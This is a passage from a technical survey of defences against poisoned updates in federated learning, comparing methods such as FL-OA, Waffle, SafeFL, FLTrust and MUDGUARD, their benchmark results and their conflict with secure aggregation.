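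An evaluator that receives another client's model can also try to reconstruct that client's training images from it. FLShield therefore sends evaluators only blends of several clients' updates. In one version, a client's own update makes up 25% of the blend, and other clients' updates make up the rest, with more weight for those that point in a similar direction. When Kabir and colleagues tried to reconstruct images from such blends, the results were unrecognizable. The defence also failed without blending, when evaluators tested each client's model separately.

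*CrowdGuard* (2022) has clients test each other's models inside secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor whose contents the device's owner can't read. This keeps the models confidential but doesn't guarantee honest votes, so the server still has to filter the feedback. The feedback can also reveal something about the evaluator. In FLShield, for example, a hospital that fills in the entry for HIV discloses that it has patients with HIV.

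Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026), in *PoCQ*, object that earlier designs for federations without a central server rely on votes that nobody else can check, because they depend on private data. In their design, small committees compare each update with others they already hold, then publish the lengths of the update's layers and a cosine similarity for every vote. Any participant can use these numbers to recompute most of the vote and expose a false one. But because the committees no longer test models on real data, an unusual honest client can stand out again. To limit the harm, the design suspends such clients only temporarily and reserves permanent exclusion for misconduct that the published record proves.

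*FIDELIS* (2025) has each client train its own detector, so no single party has to supply one. The detector looks for unusual gradients using 45 summary statistics. But every client first trains a model on the same public dataset to learn what normal gradients look like, so the method still depends on how well that dataset represents the clients' data.

### Handing the test to an outside auditor

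A server without suitable data may be able to use a company that has some as an outside auditor. In FL-OA, Zhang and colleagues (not the group behind FLDetector) have the server forward every client update to such an auditor, which holds a root dataset. The auditor scores and rescales the updates in essentially the same way as FLTrust, then sends the results back.

An earlier design, FL-Auditor, does the same with simpler scoring. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, moving the dataset to an auditor made almost no difference to accuracy. Without an attack, FL-Auditor and FLTrust both reached 74.0%. When half of the clients sent random noise, FL-Auditor reached 33.8% and FLTrust 34.4%.

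FL-OA tries to narrow the gap between the auditor's data and the clients' by changing how everyone trains. In each local step, a client or the auditor computes one gradient at its current parameters $w$ and another a short way uphill, and mixes them into $\tilde g$. This steers training towards flatter regions of the loss, where models trained on different data should disagree less. It then updates its parameters by

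$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\Big(\tilde g - \hat g + \frac{1}{\alpha}(w - W)\Big)$$

where $W$ is the shared model, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\alpha$ is a constant. The last term pulls the local model back towards the shared one. The correction $\hat g$ is a running record of how the client's own data have pulled its model away in earlier rounds, and subtracting it offsets that pull. When scoring an update, the auditor also looks at only 30% of its parameters, choosing those that are large or differ most from the other clients'.

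FL-OA was 63.0% accurate on CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 and half of the clients sending noise, almost twice the accuracy of FLTrust. Part of this lead comes from better training rather than better detection, since FL-OA was also more accurate than FLTrust without an attack (79.5%). Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy alone can't be used to compare the defences.

The auditor's data in these tests were one more share of the same Dirichlet split. In the example Zhang and colleagues give, the auditor had 382 images, 79% of them from a single class. FLTrust's 74.0% without an attack is surprisingly good for such a skewed set, since FLTrust had collapsed on CIFAR-10 at a bias probability of 0.8 in the tests by Cao and colleagues. Cao and colleagues used a root dataset of only 100 images, so the better result here supports the idea that a shortage of examples from the other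 classes caused much of that collapse.

FL-OA did much worse when each client had only two classes. Its accuracy fell below 60% even without an attack and with the auditor's root dataset balanced across all ten classes. Zhang and colleagues don't report how plain averaging does on the same split, so it isn't clear how much of the loss the audit caused. Their theorem, like FLTrust's, assumes a single data distribution, so it doesn't cover this case.

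The audit also takes time. With 20 clients per round, the server forwards 836 megabytes of updates to the auditor. In a test with the same hardware and bandwidth for every method, a round took 7.5 minutes with FL-OA and 4.1 minutes with FLTrust. The auditor sees every update, so another party could infer clients' private data.

FL-OA also depends on an honest auditor, since a dishonest one could raise the scores of malicious clients. Zhang and colleagues suggest averaging the scores of several auditors, but this is weak protection. If two honest auditors give a malicious update a score of 0 and a dishonest one gives it 1, the average is 0.33, about the score of an honest client with a single class in the orthogonal example with a balanced root dataset.

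### Summaries sent before training

Clients could instead send a short description of their data once, before training starts. Licciardi, Leo and Carbone (2026), in *Wavelet Scattering Transform and Fourier Representation for Offline Detection of Malicious Clients*, present such a method, called Waffle. Each client finds the main patterns of variation in its images by principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. If $v_i$ is the $i$-th pattern and $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation it accounts for, the client combines the top $r$ patterns and sends the server

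$$\varphi = \left|\,\Phi\!\left[\sum_{i=1}^{r} \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}\, v_i\right]\right|$$

$\Phi$ is either a Fourier transform, which splits an image into fine and coarse waves, or a wavelet scattering transform, which measures similar detail in small regions and hardly changes when the image shifts slightly. Blur removes fine detail and noise adds it, so both change $\varphi$. The wavelet version of $\varphi$ is only 16 numbers long.

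The server trains its detector on a distilled public dataset. It divides the images among made-up clients, adds noise or blur to half of these clients' images, and trains a small network to tell the two groups apart. Licciardi and colleagues argue that the public images need only be similar to the clients' images in format, resolution and texture, not in their mix of classes. This largely avoids the representativeness problem, but only because the detector's task is much narrower than judging whether an update helps the model.

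With 40% of 100 clients sending noisy or blurred data, the results were:

| Dataset | Wavelet: flagged clients that were malicious | Wavelet: malicious clients caught | Fourier: flagged clients that were malicious | Fourier: malicious clients caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 96.3% | 58.2% | 59.9% | 69.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.6% | 92.9% | 69.1% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.1% | 75.1% | 40.5% | 89.7% |

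On CIFAR-100, the Fourier version was hardly better than flagging clients at random. Judging by its figures, it wrongly flagged about 88% of honest clients. The wavelet version wrongly flagged few, and it caught 49% to 84% of malicious clients even when they made up 90% of all clients. But removing malicious clients helped the model only slightly, because their data did little harm. On CIFAR-10, plain averaging reached 48.7% accuracy with all clients, 49.6% after wavelet filtering and 50.3% with no malicious clients.

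All of these tests used nearly identical class mixes, with a Dirichlet parameter of 1,000. Class imbalance might still affect the method, because the summary comes from the client's images, which depend on its classes. A client with only photographs of ships, which contain a lot of smooth sea and sky, might look blurred next to one with only frogs. Licciardi and colleagues consider further tests unnecessary because they say class imbalance doesn't affect their method.

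Waffle is better suited to finding low-quality clients than malicious ones. Licciardi and colleagues chose noise and blur because faulty sensors often cause them. The summary doesn't include labels, so a hospital with clear X-rays but wrong diagnoses would pass. An attacker would also pass if it computed its summary from clean images and then sent harmful updates, because the server never compares the summary with the updates.

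## How the methods compare in tests

Researchers who present a new detector usually choose their own datasets, attacks and settings to test it, so results from different papers are hard to compare. It is fairer to test several methods on the same clients and against the same attacks, as Dou and colleagues did with SafeFL and seven other detectors.

### SafeFL and seven other detectors

Five of the seven methods are FLAME, FLDetector, FLTrust, FedREDefense and BackdoorIndicator. The other two are DeepSight, which uses each client's model to estimate how uniform that client's training data were, and FreqFed, which looks for unusual frequency patterns in the models' weights. Dou and colleagues used five image datasets and made 30% of clients malicious. They set $q = 0.5$ for every dataset except FEMNIST, which is already non-IID.

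The table shows detection accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients. Fang and colleagues tailored the Trim attack to the trimmed mean and the median. In the adaptive attack, the attacker knows every client's model and the server's defence. The last column gives the shared model's accuracy when nobody attacks, which was 0.85 for plain averaging.

| Method | No attack | Trim attack | Adaptive attack | Model accuracy, no attack |
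|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| FLDetector | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| FedREDefense | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| FreqFed | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| FLTrust | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| DeepSight | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| SafeFL, median version | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| SafeFL, clustering version | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

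A detector that never flags a client would score 1.00 without an attack and 0.70 in the other two tests. Under the adaptive attack, FLTrust and BackdoorIndicator scored barely above 0.70.

When nobody attacks, every rejected client is a false positive. FLAME rejected 43 of the 100 honest clients in an average round, and its model was 13 percentage points less accurate than plain averaging. Some of that loss probably comes from the noise that FLAME adds to the model. DeepSight rejected no clients, but its model was 10 points less accurate than plain averaging, so false positives can't explain all such losses.

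The harm also depends on whether the server rejects the same clients each time. If FLAME rejects a different 43 clients in every round, each client still contributes to more than half of the rounds. If it always rejects the same 43, the model never learns from their data. Dou and colleagues average detection accuracy over all rounds, which doesn't distinguish between these cases.

FLAME's accuracy also rises with the share of malicious clients. Under the backdoor attack with scaled-up updates, it was 0.57, 0.69, 0.78, 0.84 and 0.89 at malicious shares of 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. A filter that always kept 57 honest clients and rejected the rest would score 0.57, 0.67, 0.77, 0.87 and 0.97. FLAME keeps one cluster of just over half the clients, so its accuracy probably rises mostly because more of the clients it would reject anyway are malicious.

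Under the Trim attack, FLDetector's accuracy was 0.96 when every client took part in every round, but fell to between 0.75 and 0.77 when the server sampled between 20% and 80% of clients per round. This fits FLDetector's reliance on each client's previous update.

### Errors in the published figures

Several of these results can't be right as published, including the accuracies for the median version of SafeFL. That version flags half of the clients, so its accuracy can't exceed 0.90 when 40% of clients are malicious, but Dou and colleagues report 0.97 under the Trim attack.

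The precision and recall figures suggest how the two error columns mentioned earlier came to be swapped. FLDetector has a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 1.00 in the test where it apparently accepted every client. These values make sense only if "positive" means honest, which would make a "false positive" a malicious client that the server accepts.

With the columns swapped back, SafeFL's clustering version flagged 6% of honest clients and missed 3% of malicious ones under the adaptive attack. With 30 malicious clients out of 100, about 87% of the clients it flags are malicious. If only one client in 100 were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, it would flag about six honest clients for every malicious one, so a server that permanently excluded flagged clients would exclude mostly honest ones.

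Some results also seem to have been copied by mistake. DeepSight has identical precision, recall and F1 scores under the Trim attack and the scaled-up backdoor attack on all five datasets. Under the scaled-up backdoor attack, SafeFL's results for five numbers of clients match its results for five proportions of malicious clients.

It is unclear whether a higher $q$ means more or less data skew. Dou and colleagues write that FLDetector struggles when clients' data differ greatly, but under the Trim attack its accuracy rises from 0.89 at $q = 0.1$, where the data should be IID, to 1.00 at $q = 0.9$. Seven of the other eight methods in the table also do better at 0.9 than at 0.1. DeepSight reaches 0.94 at $q = 0.9$ but only 0.78 when each client has three classes. Dou and colleagues also write that training failed to converge when clients had only one or two classes, although at $q = 0.9$ about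 90% of each client's data should come from a single class.

All of this would make sense if 0.1 was actually the most skewed setting in the experiments. This is an easy mix-up because papers use opposite scales. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, $q = 0.9$ means high skew. In *FedBAP* (2025), a backdoor defence, the parameter $h$ is 1.0 for IID data and falls as skew increases.

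SafeFL's clustering version did well at both ends of the scale, so its apparent tolerance of skew holds whichever way the scale runs. Its lead over the other methods is often large enough that a few copying errors wouldn't erase it. Differences of a few hundredths between the other methods mean little.

### A benchmark without a favourite

*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares 17 defences under 15 attacks and proposes none of its own. Its research group is separate from those behind FLDetector and FL-OA. Its benchmark, FLPoison, covers MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with IID data and with a Dirichlet split with parameter 0.5. The benchmark measures how well the final model works, not which clients the server flags, and it doesn't include SafeFL or FLDetector.

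The table gives model accuracy in percent under attacks that manipulate updates, averaged over both datasets and two training procedures. In one, clients take a single training step per round, and in the other they train for longer. DnC finds the direction in which the updates vary most and drops the updates that lie furthest along it.

| Defence | IID | Non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 84 | 80 |
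| DnC | 86 | 67 |
| FLAME | 83 | 61 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80 | 61 |
| Centred clipping | 72 | 57 |
| Plain averaging | 67 | 53 |
| Krum | 70 | 48 |
| Bucketing with Krum | 48 | 31 |

FLTrust lost the least accuracy on non-IID data, but it was the only one of the 17 defences with trusted server data, which came from the same distribution as the clients' data. The best average among the other 16 defences was 67%.

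Krum beat plain averaging on IID data but did worse on non-IID data. Bucketing, which is meant for non-IID data, did worse than no defence in both cases, perhaps because one malicious client can spoil a whole group.

The MinMax attack can do more harm when honest clients' updates differ more. The attacker makes its update as harmful as it can while keeping it no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. On MNIST with one training step per round, accuracy under MinMax, averaged over all defences, was 87.2% with IID data and 27.6% with non-IID data.

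Zhang and colleagues score defences against backdoors and other attacks on training data by adding the share of accuracy the model keeps to the share of attack attempts that fail, so a perfect defence scores 2. The best defences scored about 1.8 on IID data and 1.6 on non-IID data. For example, a model that keeps all its accuracy but has a backdoor that works 40% of the time would score 1.6.

FLTrust's strong results here are hard to reconcile with those of Dou and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 with $q = 0.5$, the scaled-up backdoor worked on 45% of stamped images under FLTrust in their tests, compared with 2% in the tests by Cao and colleagues. Dou and colleagues used a larger share of malicious clients (30% instead of 20%), but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap, since FLTrust withstood far larger shares in Cao and colleagues' tests. Differences in the implementation or the root dataset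 seem more likely.

*BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, lists implementation errors among the reasons published results are unreliable. It also notes that papers use different learning rates and different Dirichlet parameters, such as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9.

### Why good results may not carry over

Most tests vary only the clients' mix of classes, and often just moderately. FLPoison uses a single Dirichlet value of 0.5 for its non-IID data, and *FedIDM* (2026) uses the same value by default, with 250 clients. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers have paid little attention to clients whose inputs or data quality differ. *ProDiGy* (2025) is a partial exception because it also tests its defence on FEMNIST, where the differences come from people's handwriting.

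In *ProDiGy*'s tests on CIFAR-10, with three of ten clients malicious, taking several local training steps and keeping a running average of each client's gradients both made existing defences more robust on IID data, but neither helped consistently on strongly non-IID data.

The choice of attack can also change which method looks best. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) compares its own method with others under several attacks, including one called MC that exploits differences between clients' data. One of the other methods, D-SHB-DW, outperformed the paper's own in a test where attackers reversed their updates, but D-SHB-DW's accuracy fell severely under MC.

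An attack can also look weak because its settings are wrong. In FLPoison, A Little Is Enough worked well on MNIST but poorly on CIFAR-10, where the standard formula made its changes to the updates too small. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attacker would have to adjust their size by hand. Testing a defence against the standard version on CIFAR-10 therefore does not test it against the attack at full strength.

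A defence's performance also depends on its settings. FoolsGold failed to run on CIFAR-10 in FLPoison because its settings didn't suit the task. With non-IID CIFAR-10 data and one training step per round, DeepSight's average accuracy was 23.6%, compared with 51.1% for plain averaging, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to settings that depend on the data. SafeFL likewise depends on the choice of clustering algorithms. A researcher can tune that choice on the test itself, but the operator of a real server can't.

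### What each kind of method needs

The methods also differ in what they need from the server and the clients:

| Method | Trusted data | Honest majority | Record of past rounds | Extra work for clients | Sees individual updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server-held data (Zeno, FLTrust) | Yes | No | No | None | Yes |
| Comparing updates (Krum, FLAME) | No | Yes | No | None | Yes |
| Penalizing similar updates (FoolsGold) | No | No | Yes | None | Yes |
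| Client histories (FLDetector) | No | Usually | Yes | None | Yes |
| Generated inputs (SafeFL, FedNIA) | No | Yes | Past shared models (SafeFL) | None | Yes |
| Votes on the shared model (BaFFLe) | No | Among evaluators | Past shared models | Testing about 20 models | No |
| Class-by-class reports (FLShield) | No | Among evaluators for each class | No | Testing blended updates | Yes |
| Outside auditor (FL-OA) | Held by the auditor | No, but an honest auditor | Kept by clients | A second gradient per step | Yes, as does the auditor |
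| Reported losses (FL-LTD) | No | No | Yes | Reporting losses | No |
| Data summaries (Waffle) | A public dataset | No | No | One summary | No |

The last two methods need little, but they rely on clients to report honestly. Keeping records can also take a lot of storage. On CIFAR-10, Dou and colleagues report 21.7 gigabytes for FLDetector and 13.7 gigabytes for SafeFL.

*Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the server compares how the clients' models respond to a small set of clean test images. The method reached an average F1 score of 97.6% across 30 attack configurations, but it needs both trusted data and an honest majority of clients.

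Secure hardware could supply another kind of evidence. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) presents Sentinel, which uses remote attestation, a way for a device to prove which program it has run. In its tests, no targeted attack succeeded on either IID or non-IID data. Sentinel also avoids treating a client as suspicious just because its data are unusual. But an attacker can still run the right program on false data, and work by Farhadkhani and colleagues suggests that this can do as much harm as sending false updates.

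### The conflict with secure aggregation

Most of the methods in the table need to see individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Suppose three hospitals want to send the values 2, 3 and 40. They agree on random masks of 17, −5 and −12, which add up to zero, and send 19, −2 and 28. The server can add these to get the true total, 45, but it can't tell that one hospital's original value was far larger than the others.

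Methods that don't inspect updates avoid part of this problem. Bhaskar and colleagues say FL-LTD needs neither gradients nor validation data. But it reduces the weight of a suspicious client, and a server can't reweight an update it sees only as part of a sum. The server would have to leave the client out of later rounds instead.

The server could also use secure aggregation within small groups and compare the groups' totals, but this has the same drawbacks as bucketing.

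Clients could instead add noise to their models before sending them, and the server could still inspect each one. In tests by Dou and colleagues with no attack, the strongest noise lowered the accuracy of plain averaging on CIFAR-10 from 0.85 to 0.70. Under the Trim attack, it lowered the detection accuracy of SafeFL's clustering version from 1.00 to 0.86.

A more ambitious solution is to run the detector on hidden updates. *MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier systems that do this. FLAME can divide its work between two servers, with each client splitting its update into parts that reveal nothing on their own. The servers then cluster the updates together without seeing them, provided that they follow the protocol and don't pool what they hold. EIFFeL turns an existing check, such as FLTrust's, into additions and multiplications that can be done on hidden updates,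 and adds up only the updates that pass. According to Wang and colleagues, both systems can produce a model no better than guessing if half or more of the clients are malicious. Hiding the updates also doesn't improve the check itself, so EIFFeL still needs a good root dataset if it uses FLTrust's check.

MUDGUARD is meant to work without trusted data or an honest majority of clients. It uses more than two servers, fewer than half of which may be malicious. The servers cluster hidden updates by similarity but don't try to decide which cluster is honest. They average each cluster separately and return each average only to the clients in that cluster, so malicious clients mostly affect one another.

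Wang and colleagues report that accuracy under untargeted attacks averaged about 0.8 percentage points below that of plain averaging without an attack. Targeted attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time. The main drawback is the extra communication. For a large network trained on CIFAR-10, a round took 48 seconds and used 5,909 megabytes of traffic, compared with about 24 seconds and 758 megabytes for ordinary federated learning.

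MUDGUARD may still disadvantage honest clients with unusual data. If it puts a children's hospital in a cluster of its own, the hospital gets a model trained only on its own data, and the other hospitals' models are trained without its data on children. If it puts the hospital in a cluster with malicious clients, they can recover the hospital's update by subtracting their own from the combined result. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this privacy risk for any honest client that ends up in the wrong cluster.
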